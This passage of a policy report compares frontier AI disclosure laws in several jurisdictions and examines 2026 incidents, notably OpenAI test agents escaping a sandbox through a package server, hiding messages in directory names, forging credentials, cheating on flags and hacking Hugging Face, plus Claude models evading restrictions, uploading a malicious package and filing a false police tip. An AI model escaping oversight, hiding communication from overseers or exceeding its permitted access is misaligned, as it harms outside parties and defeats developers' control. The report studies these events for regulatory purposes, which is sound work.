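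| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models; more duties above 10^25 FLOP or after designation |
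| **Public information** | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report and summary | Summary of training content; summaries of framework and model report where necessary |
| **Officials only** | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | As in California, plus ownership statement | As in California, plus ownership statement | Technical documentation on request; full framework and model report; incident reports |
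| **Incident deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| **Permitted redactions** | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws; company must explain them and keep the original for five years | As in California | As in California, but auditors see the original | Commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
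| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Start** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |

### China and South Korea

China regulates services more than models. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice this happens before launch, which gives China a form of pre-release review that the American states lack. The accompanying technical standard requires companies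 to test the model with a large set of questions and show that it refuses at least 95% of those it should refuse. Most of the risks listed in the standard concern political content, discrimination, commercial violations and personal rights, with little on weapons or loss of control. The public can see which services have registered but not the assessments. The measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a model used only internally needs no filing.

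South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to systems that reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP and meet further conditions on how advanced they are and how serious their risks are. A company with such a system must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine of 30 million won, roughly $20,000, is too small to be the main reason for a company that can afford 10^26 FLOP to comply.

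### One model under four regimes

Suppose a company earns $600 million in 2027, its first year above $500 million. On 1 November 2027 it starts training a model that will take 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It finishes on 1 March 2028, uses the model internally for three months, and releases it in the United States and Europe on 1 June. It has signed the European Code and operates in all three states. By 2028 all the duties described above are in force.

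The EU's rules apply first. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. It knows this before training starts because it has planned a run twenty times that size, so the latest reasonable date for notification is mid-November. Under the Code, it then has four weeks to complete its safety framework and another five business days to give the AI Office a copy.

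In America the company is already a frontier developer in November, because it has started training. It becomes a large one on 1 January 2028, because its revenue in the preceding calendar year was $600 million. It must have a framework on its website, as all three states require, and ownership statements on file in New York and Illinois. Illinois's audit duty starts on 31 March, 90 days after the company first qualifies as large. The audit is annual, so the company may well release the model before an auditor has reported.

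Between March and June, while only its staff use the model, the company does not have to tell the public that the model exists, but it must send all three states a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are normally due every three months, so at least one should fall due before release. However, California lets the company choose another reasonable schedule, while New York's office must agree to any alternative. If a critical safety incident occurs in this period, the company must report it to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days.

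By 1 June the company must publish one transparency report that meets the requirements of all three states, with the risk summaries in machine-readable form for Illinois. For the EU it must publish its summary of training content, give technical information to companies that build on the model, and send the AI Office its model report. The Code lets the company send the full model report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version on time.

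If the company broke one of these rules, an EU fine of 3% of its turnover would be $18 million, while each state could fine it at most $1 million for a first violation. If its revenue were $400 million, the states would not require a framework, risk summary or audit from it, but its EU duties would be the same. If it had used 8 × 10^25 FLOP, this model would not bring it under any of the three state laws, but all its EU duties would remain.

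### Which companies should the law cover?

As the example shows, coverage depends heavily on two numbers, which the legislatures knew would become outdated. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria are sensible, but they favour tests that are easy to apply over tests that closely track danger.

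Training computation does well on the first two. A company plans and pays for its computation months ahead, so it will almost certainly know beforehand if it is going to cross the threshold. Outsiders can check the figure only roughly, and only if they know the model's number of active parameters (those used to process each piece of text, or token) and the number of tokens in its training data. A common approximation multiplies these two numbers together and then by six. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, although V3 competed with the best American models of its day.

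The main weakness of a compute threshold is that it can miss efficient models like this one. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, an ability that first takes 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 after 27 months. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the state definitions do not explicitly cover the computation used to produce those outputs. They also do not count the computation a model uses to reason before it answers, which can improve its performance substantially.

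A fixed threshold can also become too broad as training runs grow. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, many of them no longer near the frontier. In a 2024 paper on compute thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for using compute as a first filter to identify models worth examining, and other evidence to determine what the company must then do. That approach seems right for disclosure, where wrongly including a harmless model means some extra paperwork for its developer, but much less so for a rule that blocks releases.

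Revenue thresholds protect small companies from heavy costs, and revenue is easy to audit. But revenue measures past sales, and a start-up can raise enough money to train a frontier model before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, which a former chief scientist of OpenAI co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion in its first year without a product. Such a company could reach 10^26 FLOP and have to give the states only basic facts and incident reports, with no civil penalty if it failed to do so. Because the laws use the previous year's revenue, they also take longer to cover a company that grows quickly. A test that counted spending on computation as well as revenue would fix most of these problems.

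The law is ultimately meant to address what models can do, and a test of measured capability would cover a small model that could help build a weapon while exempting a large but harmless one. But someone must test the model before anyone knows whether the law requires testing. A company could avoid its duties by running tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and it could not know in advance whether a planned model would be covered. A workable version would require inexpensive standard tests for a wide group of models and reserve the demanding duties for those that score highly. This requires agreed tests, which don't yet exist for most dangers.

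The EU partly solves the problem by letting the Commission designate additional models, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission considers benchmark results, the number of users and other evidence. This is the best available way to cover an efficient model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable. But the Commission needs information to designate a model, and it will usually have little about one that nobody outside the company has seen. Designation also takes time, which matters if the model's weights are already online. Case-by-case decisions also leave companies less certain about their duties, so the EU lets them argue against designation and later ask for a review.

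Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, proposed regulating the company instead of the model. The law would cover any company that spent more than a set amount on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion a year, and would address how it manages risk across all of its work. Spending is harder to disguise than the size of a single training run. The same rules would also apply while a company trained, tested and internally used successive models, so regulators would not have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. The approach would miss a cheap but dangerous model from a small laboratory, and it could cover a large company whose AI work is mundane.

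The American laws already combine rules for companies with rules for models. A company is covered if it has one large model and enough revenue, and the framework and whistleblower protections then apply across the company. But some duties still depend on the definition of a "frontier model" as one that *was trained* with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, this definition excludes the model in the example for the first half of its training, which took about two months and gave it a great deal of capability. If the model had deceived its developers in December, the company could have argued that it had nothing to report. The legislatures could fix this by applying the incident rules to any model that a company intends to train past the threshold.

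State disclosure laws are also hard to apply to foreign open-weight models. The laws do not exempt these models, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU act covers providers in third countries. But many of these models may fall below 10^26 FLOP, and a state attorney general has little power over a company with no staff or assets in America. An American cloud company that offers the model to customers is not a frontier developer either, because it did not train the model. Nor is a start-up that fine-tunes it, unless the start-up itself uses more than 10^26 operations. A powerful model could therefore be widely used in America without anyone owing the states any disclosure. Lawmakers could put some duties on large hosts, which are easier to reach, but anyone with enough hardware could still run the model privately.

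### Internal use and automated research

Most disclosure duties begin at release, but a model can be dangerous well before then. Staff may give it access to the company's code and computers, a thief may copy its weights, or it may act against its instructions, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face breach. The AI Act mostly exempts models used only for research and development before they reach the market, though signatories of the Code also promise to assess risks during development.

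The American states go further by requiring companies to submit summaries of any internal-use assessments they make, but they let each company decide in its framework how often to make them and how thorough they should be. A company that rarely assesses its internal models will have little to submit. The summaries are also confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the states receive anything useful.

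Several proposals would require more. Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagree about much of AI policy, but in 2024 they suggested that companies tell the public when they first observe a major new capability in a model, whether or not they have released it. In a 2025 paper on internal deployment, Apollo Research proposed that companies set rules for which staff and which AI systems may use an unreleased model, and give the government limited information about its abilities and safeguards. ARI has proposed quarterly filings, which would give officials a regular view of work that may not reach the public for months, if ever.

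The most important internal use may be AI research. If models do much of the work of building their successors, capabilities could grow faster than regulators expect, and the company's staff may understand less about how each new model was made. None of the three state laws mentions automated AI research. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, crimes that models commit without supervision, and models evading control. A company that automated most of its research would therefore have to disclose this only if it linked the automation to one of those dangers in its own assessment.

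A rule requiring companies to report automation needs a good measure of it, and the obvious ones can mislead. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time in a research project, and AI makes it ten times faster. Coding now takes 4% of the original time and everything else still takes 60%, so the project takes 64% as long. The company could truthfully report that AI writes nearly all of its code, though its research moves only about 1.6 times as fast. If AI made the other tasks ten times faster too, research would move ten times as fast, but the share of code written by AI would barely change.

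A useful filing would include how long comparable projects take, how much computation AI agents use for experiments they chose themselves, and how much of their work a person reviews. Companies would have to agree on definitions before anyone could compare their answers. Anthropic has had trouble defining its own threshold for automated research, which suggests that the first definitions will be poor. Some of the figures would also interest competitors, which is a reason to send them to a regulator in confidence.

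If AI doubled the pace of research, a quarterly filing would cover what used to be six months of progress, and a company might train and start using a new model between two filings. Besides regular reports, a regulator would need prompt notice when a company crossed an agreed level of automation.

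## What have the disclosure laws brought to light so far?

In the eleven months after California's SB 53 took effect, the public learned much about dangerous behaviour by AI models, but little of it came through the law. The most serious case, a break-in at the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, fell outside California's reporting requirement, and the two companies involved disclosed it voluntarily. The state learned through an ordinary investigation how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

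### Frameworks, reports and one disputed release

The large developers mostly met the duty to publish by releasing the kinds of documents they already produced. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework followed in May 2026. System cards, which companies used to publish by choice, now also serve as the transparency reports the law requires, so it is hard to tell how much of this material exists because of the law. The clearer change is that a company can now break the law by violating its own framework.

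The first public test of that rule came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity level in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without following its own safety commitments (Fortune, 2026). The group argued that the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception and sabotage, for any model at that level.

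OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. Its substitute tests and its own experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI may be right about the model, but it wrote the ambiguous rule, interpreted it after the release, and ran the tests that showed the exception applied. In July other OpenAI models worked together for days on an attack nobody had ordered. Those models were more capable, so the attack does not prove the Midas Project's case, but it shows how much depended on the judgement about autonomy.

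The public knows little about what companies have reported to California's Office of Emergency Services. According to CalMatters (2025), the office shares incident reports with legislators and the governor, sometimes after companies have removed what they regard as trade secrets. The office's first annual summary is due in 2027. In Europe, the AI Office receives most of its information in confidence, so little has become public in the four months since enforcement began in August 2026.

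### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must attack software and retrieve a hidden string of text, known as a flag. To measure the most its models could do, the company had reduced the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But the sandboxes could fetch software packages through an internal server running Artifactory, and that server could reach the internet.

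OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the trouble had begun during training. On 12 May an agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May another agent made the server send a request to the internet on its behalf. The notes grew into a message board where agents shared such tricks, and by 26 June some agents had administrator access to the server. An internal team noticed the message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the next stage did not know how important this was.

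On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board. The company then resumed testing, and by 8 July agents had created a new board by encoding messages in directory names.

Agents that were stuck on their tasks now looked for answers elsewhere. On 9 July one broke into an application a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials their owners had left exposed online. On 11 July agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and a day later they had high-level access to several of its computing clusters. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. An unreleased research model did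 most of the damage. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset.

The agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face. During the attack, 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. Most agents already had the right flag by cheating, but they kept searching because they had read online that the test would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal of finding a solution.

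KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Hugging Face went public on 16 July. Meanwhile, the agents had returned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July prompted an investigation. On 20 July OpenAI realised that its models were behind the Hugging Face attack, and it disclosed this the next day.

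That first statement, OpenAI (2026), described the test environment as "highly isolated" and the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal. It did not mention the message board or the warning signs in May. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The report came on 26 August, together with a separate investigation by METR and the non-profit Redwood Research. OpenAI deserves credit for a frank account that included embarrassing passages from its models' reasoning, but it chose when to publish the account and how much to include.

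### Why the state did not require a report

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident clearly did not apply.

Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, which got deep into its research systems, but the incident did not count because they injured nobody. It still would not have counted if they had also copied the weights.

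The attack also did not count as harm from a catastrophic risk. An unsupervised cyberattack can qualify under the law, but only if the harm is on the scale of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The agents in this attack obtained only credentials and limited private data.

The remaining kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, requires no injury, and the state's conclusion about it is more debatable. The law exempts deception in tests designed to provoke it, but the exemption probably does not apply because ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking, not an escape from OpenAI's sandbox. The agents also forged administrator credentials with a stolen signing key, which looks like deception to get around OpenAI's controls. But forging a credential may deceive only a computer, and agents may have hidden messages in directory names only because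 no other channel was open.

The state would also have had to find that the behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. Snow's reading is defensible, but it came sixteen days before OpenAI published its full account, which has the best public evidence on deception. From January 2027 the same question could also arise in New York and Illinois.

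Europe's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is broader because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when no one is injured. It expects companies to report a breach within five days of becoming aware of it. The unreleased model may have fallen outside the rules because OpenAI never put it on the market, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. If the duty applied, OpenAI had to send the AI Office a confidential report by about 25 July.

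### A request, an order and a lawsuit

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for such changes. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections against models that circumvent a company's internal security.

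The proposal would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Its use of the word "could" means it would also cover some failed attempts. But an agent that took over its own developer's network would not trigger the reporting rule, because that harms no third party. The duty to monitor is probably more valuable than the reporting rule, since OpenAI's worst failure was taking so long to notice.

Governor Newsom responded in September by ordering state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of SB 1047, the stricter bill he vetoed in 2024. Only the legislature, not an executive order, can change the definition of a critical safety incident.

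The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November under older laws. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. No court has ruled on these allegations.

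The complaint also contains facts that no disclosure law had produced. It states that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It lists other targets of OpenAI's agents, including a foreign government's databases of sensitive health information. It also conflicts with OpenAI's August account of how the company learned that it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it found out only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, while the August account credits the company's own security alert. A dated report to a regulator, with penalties for false statements, would have made the discrepancy much easier to resolve.

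General consumer law has advantages here. California does not have to show a catastrophe, and *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) notes that the state wants the court to make OpenAI change its business practices as well as pay penalties. But an investigation starts only when officials suspect something, whereas a routine duty to report would not depend on officials knowing what to ask for. A company can also resist an investigation. The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports the further claim that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

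### Anthropic's incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

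In October Anthropic reported a wider set of mishaps in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

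In one of these actions, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). A false lead in a murder case could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, and the police could not guard against more of them until they knew the source.

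None of these cases appears to meet SB 53's definition. Haiku is also Anthropic's small model and may not have been trained with enough computation to count as a frontier model. The table compares three reporting rules: the current law, OpenAI's proposal, and a hypothetical duty to report any unauthorised action that a model takes on somebody else's system.

| Incident | SB 53 now | OpenAI's proposal | Any unauthorised action on an outside system |
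|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents gain internet access, late May | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | No, according to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Agents take over OpenAI's research cluster, July | Arguable | No | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 uploads a malicious package | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to the police | No | No | Yes |

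OpenAI's proposal would cover the incident that prompted it but not the police tip, which involved no security breach and exposed no secrets. The third rule would cover every case that directly affected outsiders, but it might not cover the internet access in May, which gave OpenAI its best chance to prevent the attack.

### What should a reporting rule look like?

To catch such early warnings, a rule would have to cover near misses, including sandbox escapes that have not yet hurt anyone. If such a rule had been in force with California's 15-day deadline, a report on the internet access of 26 May would have been due by 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, a report on the security incident that OpenAI opened on 5 July would have been due on 8 July, one day before an agent broke into the application on Modal.

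A report might not have stopped the attack, since officials would have had to understand it and act within days. The duty to report might have helped more inside OpenAI. One team had seen the agents communicating, and another was repairing the server without knowing what that meant. A company that can be penalized for failing to report has a strong reason to make sure such observations reach the same person.

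The obvious drawback is the number of reports. OpenAI alone would have had to report more than 80 losses of control, some of them probably trivial. If every odd action by a test agent required a full report, regulators could overlook serious incidents, and companies might look less hard for problems. A reasonable compromise would be to require a prompt report of any incident that reaches an outsider's system or defeats a major internal control, and a periodic list of the rest. Officials could use the list to notice, for example, that attempts to escape had tripled since the last model.

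SB 53 relies first on the developer to judge whether its own product has shown "materially increased catastrophic risk". This is hard to judge even for a neutral expert, and a company has obvious reasons to answer no. Factual triggers would be better, such as whether the model reached a network that was off limits, used credentials nobody had given it, or changed something on another organisation's system. An engineer can usually establish these facts on the day of the incident. The law provides some check on the developer's judgement by letting members of the public report incidents too, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. Hugging Face could have used that route, though it did not know whose models were responsible when it discovered the attack.

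Shorter deadlines would have made little difference to the first announcement of the Hugging Face case. OpenAI went public one day after it made the connection, and California's 15 days would have run until 4 August. The long delays came before OpenAI made the connection, while nobody there understood what was happening, and after the announcement, while the public waited for a full account. The delay in Philadelphia was also partly due to a failure to detect the incident. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does not speed up discovery, and may even give the company a reason not to look. The law therefore needs to pair the deadline with a duty to monitor, and to set a fixed date for a fuller report after the first short one.

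Some secrecy is necessary at first. The agents had found unknown flaws in software that other companies also use, and publishing the details before the makers could repair them would have helped criminals. That reason weakens once the flaws are fixed, but California's confidentiality does not end then. The anonymised annual summary may not contain enough detail for another developer to avoid the same mistake. The law also does not require companies to tell the people affected, though companies have told many victims voluntarily. The Philadelphia police had a better claim to prompt notice than any state office.

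The reports will be of little use unless someone competent reads them. The Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with disasters such as fires and earthquakes, and is unfamiliar with material like an AI developer's account of forged credentials. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53, lists how the state sorts incident information among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. It predicts that incidents will become more frequent and more serious, and calls on the state to ensure it receives enough information about them, strengthen its ability to evaluate models, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

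The report's contributors know the law and the industry well, and some have a stake in the outcome. One author now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. The report's verdict that SB 53 is a "critical first step" is therefore not impartial. But the move to the emergency office also suggests that the state is acquiring the expertise it needs. The attorney general is also building expertise through a new AI oversight programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

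### When a company stays silent

If a company does not recognise an incident or hides it, the state may learn of it only from an employee. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain staff who report dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who used it on the company's response.

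The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover fewer people than they may seem to. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who is eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes contractors and many engineers who might be the first to notice a problem.

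Suppose that in May an engineer who maintained the Artifactory server had found the agents' notes, failed to interest a manager, and gone to the attorney general. The law probably does not cover employees who maintain package servers. Even an employee in a covered job would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking SB 53 or that it posed a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Agents passing notes about a missing file would hardly have met that standard, and if the incident was not reportable, OpenAI broke no law by keeping quiet about it.

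California's general whistleblower law protects a much wider range of employees than SB 53 does, but mainly when they report something they reasonably believe to be illegal. It helps least with dangers that are not yet illegal, and SB 53 was supposed to fill that gap. The legislature could fix this by protecting anyone who works on a frontier model, including contractors, and by letting them report the near misses that a broader incident rule would require the company to disclose.

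## Why make disclosure a legal duty?

OpenAI and Anthropic announced their break-ins of 2026 although no disclosure law seems to have required them to. The case for still making disclosure a legal duty starts with information asymmetry, the economists' term for one side knowing much more than the other. A developer chooses the tests, watches a model fail during training, and sees versions that nobody outside the company will ever use, while customers see only the finished product.

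Markets often cope with this problem. The buyer of a used car knows less than the seller but can pay a mechanic to inspect it. The problem is harder to solve with AI because the people at risk often aren't the buyers. If a criminal uses a model to help shut down a hospital's computers, the patients never had a chance to choose a safer model. Economists call such harm to third parties a negative externality. Customers have little reason to pay extra to prevent it, so a developer that doesn't disclose the danger loses few sales.

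### Will good companies expose the bad ones?

A famous argument in economics, versions of which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981, suggests that a disclosure law is unnecessary. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) explains that the company with the best product has a reason to prove its quality, because buyers will otherwise be unable to tell it from the rest. Once it has done so, the second-best company has the same reason, and so on. Buyers can then assume that any company still silent has the worst product. Economists call this process unravelling.

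Suppose three developers have safety scores of 10, 6 and 2, and customers will pay $1 for each point of safety. Customers know the three scores but not which developer has which, so they assume that any silent developer has the average score of those that are silent. If all three stay silent, customers treat each as a 6. The safest developer can therefore gain $4 by proving that it scored 10. The other two now average 4, so the middle developer can gain $2 by proving that it scored 6. Customers then know that the remaining developer scored 2, even if it stays silent.

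If proving a score costs 3, the safest developer still discloses, because 10 minus 3 leaves 7, which is more than the 6 it would earn by staying silent. The middle developer stays silent, because it would be left with 3 if it disclosed and gets 4 if it doesn't. Customers then treat the remaining two developers as equally safe, and the one with the dangerous model earns twice what it would if customers knew its score.

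A law is not necessarily better in this case. Dranove and Jin cite a 1982 result by Boyan Jovanovic, who showed that compulsory disclosure is excessive if cost is the only reason companies don't disclose. In the example, the law would make two developers spend a total of 6 to move 2 from one to the other. But the spending could be worthwhile if the information led someone to make a model safer or to avoid a dangerous one.

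The argument fails if the danger falls only on outsiders and customers don't care about it. Customers then pay as much for a product that scores 2 as for one that scores 10, so the safest developer gains nothing by proving its score, and even the smallest cost would stop it from doing so. If customers cared a quarter as much about outsiders as about themselves, it would still gain only 1, which doesn't cover a cost of 3. A law could make all three developers publish their scores, but most customers would still ignore the scores. Publication would reduce the danger only if somebody else acted on the scores, such as a regulator, an insurer or the people at risk.

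Silence is also hard to interpret when some companies don't know how safe their models are. Add a fourth developer that has not tested its model, and suppose customers expect an untested model to score 6. The worst developer can now hide its score, even if disclosure is free. Once the developers that scored 10 and 6 have disclosed, customers can't tell the two silent companies apart, so they expect a score of 4 from each. The economist Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985. A company can exploit customers' uncertainty by not testing, and a duty to publish every result may make that more tempting, so a disclosure law also has to require the tests.

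Unravelling depends on several other conditions that AI doesn't meet. Safety would have to be a single quality that customers can compare, but a model may be safe in biology and dangerous in hacking. Customers would also have to notice when a company withholds information and penalize it for doing so. If they did, xAI would probably not disclose so much less than IBM.

A company may also stay silent to protect its whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarettes, where even the makers of less harmful brands did not want to discuss the long-term effects of smoking. Similarly, a developer that proves its model deceives people less often than a rival's also reminds customers that AI models deceive people. Hacking ability is a partial exception, because disclosing it also advertises how capable the model is.

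### What happened when other industries had to disclose?

The best-known evidence comes from restaurants. In January 1998, after a television report on filthy kitchens, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card with their hygiene grade after each inspection. Cities in the county required restaurants to display the card at different times, so Jin and Leslie could compare restaurants that had to show it with others that could choose. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, their paper, uses every inspection result from 1996 to 1998 and tax records for 13,544 restaurants.

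According to the magazine Choices, only a quarter of restaurants had A-grade hygiene before hygiene grade cards were introduced. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue had not depended on its score before, but with the cards an A brought in about 5% more than a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. Restaurants that could choose whether to display the card improved almost as much as those that had to. This fits the unravelling argument, but these restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory soon.

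Later research undermined the claim that the cards reduced illness. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California before the cards were introduced. Illness then fell across the region as the outbreak subsided. The original method produced the same "effect" in southern Californian counties that had not changed their restaurant grading. By then, nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide had adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators had cited the illness figure in 61% of the debates the researchers identified.

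Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings, that scores rose and that customers responded. But Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to rule out the possibility that inspectors were simply marking more generously. Without it, the remaining findings don't establish that the food became safer. AI developers could likewise improve their published test scores without making their models safer. Los Angeles also had two advantages that AI lacks: government inspectors awarded the grades, and the customer who read the card was the person who might fall ill.

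Pollution resembles AI more closely, because a factory's neighbours cannot protect themselves by buying from someone else. Since 1987, many American factories have had to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, and the government publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, although the inventory sets no limits on releases. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most when the figures were published went on to cut their releases more than others in their industry. The pressure to cut releases may therefore have come from investors rather than customers.

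Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, doubts that disclosure caused most of the reduction in toxic releases. She found that much of the reduction at oil refineries was a by-product of ordinary limits on other pollutants. Refineries that spent more on controlling those pollutants also released fewer toxic chemicals. She also criticized earlier share-price studies for treating each company's loss as a separate event, even though all the emissions figures came out on the same day. When she corrected for this, oil companies' share prices showed no significant reaction.

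Refineries were cleaner in states that had set their own goals for reducing toxic releases. Bui concluded that if the inventory did reduce pollution, it most probably did so by giving state and local governments data to act on. This suggests that an AI disclosure law will achieve more if a regulator has the power and staff to use what companies report.

The factories also reported on themselves. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from government pollution monitors and found that the monitors did not always record a matching fall when factories reported large reductions. For lead and nitric acid, the first digits of the reported figures did not follow the pattern expected of accurate data. AI companies' test results raise the same problem, and there is no independent check on them unless outsiders can test the model.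 Cohen (2001), who had co-written the favourable share-price study, warned in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* that nobody can assume another disclosure programme will succeed without knowing why this one did.

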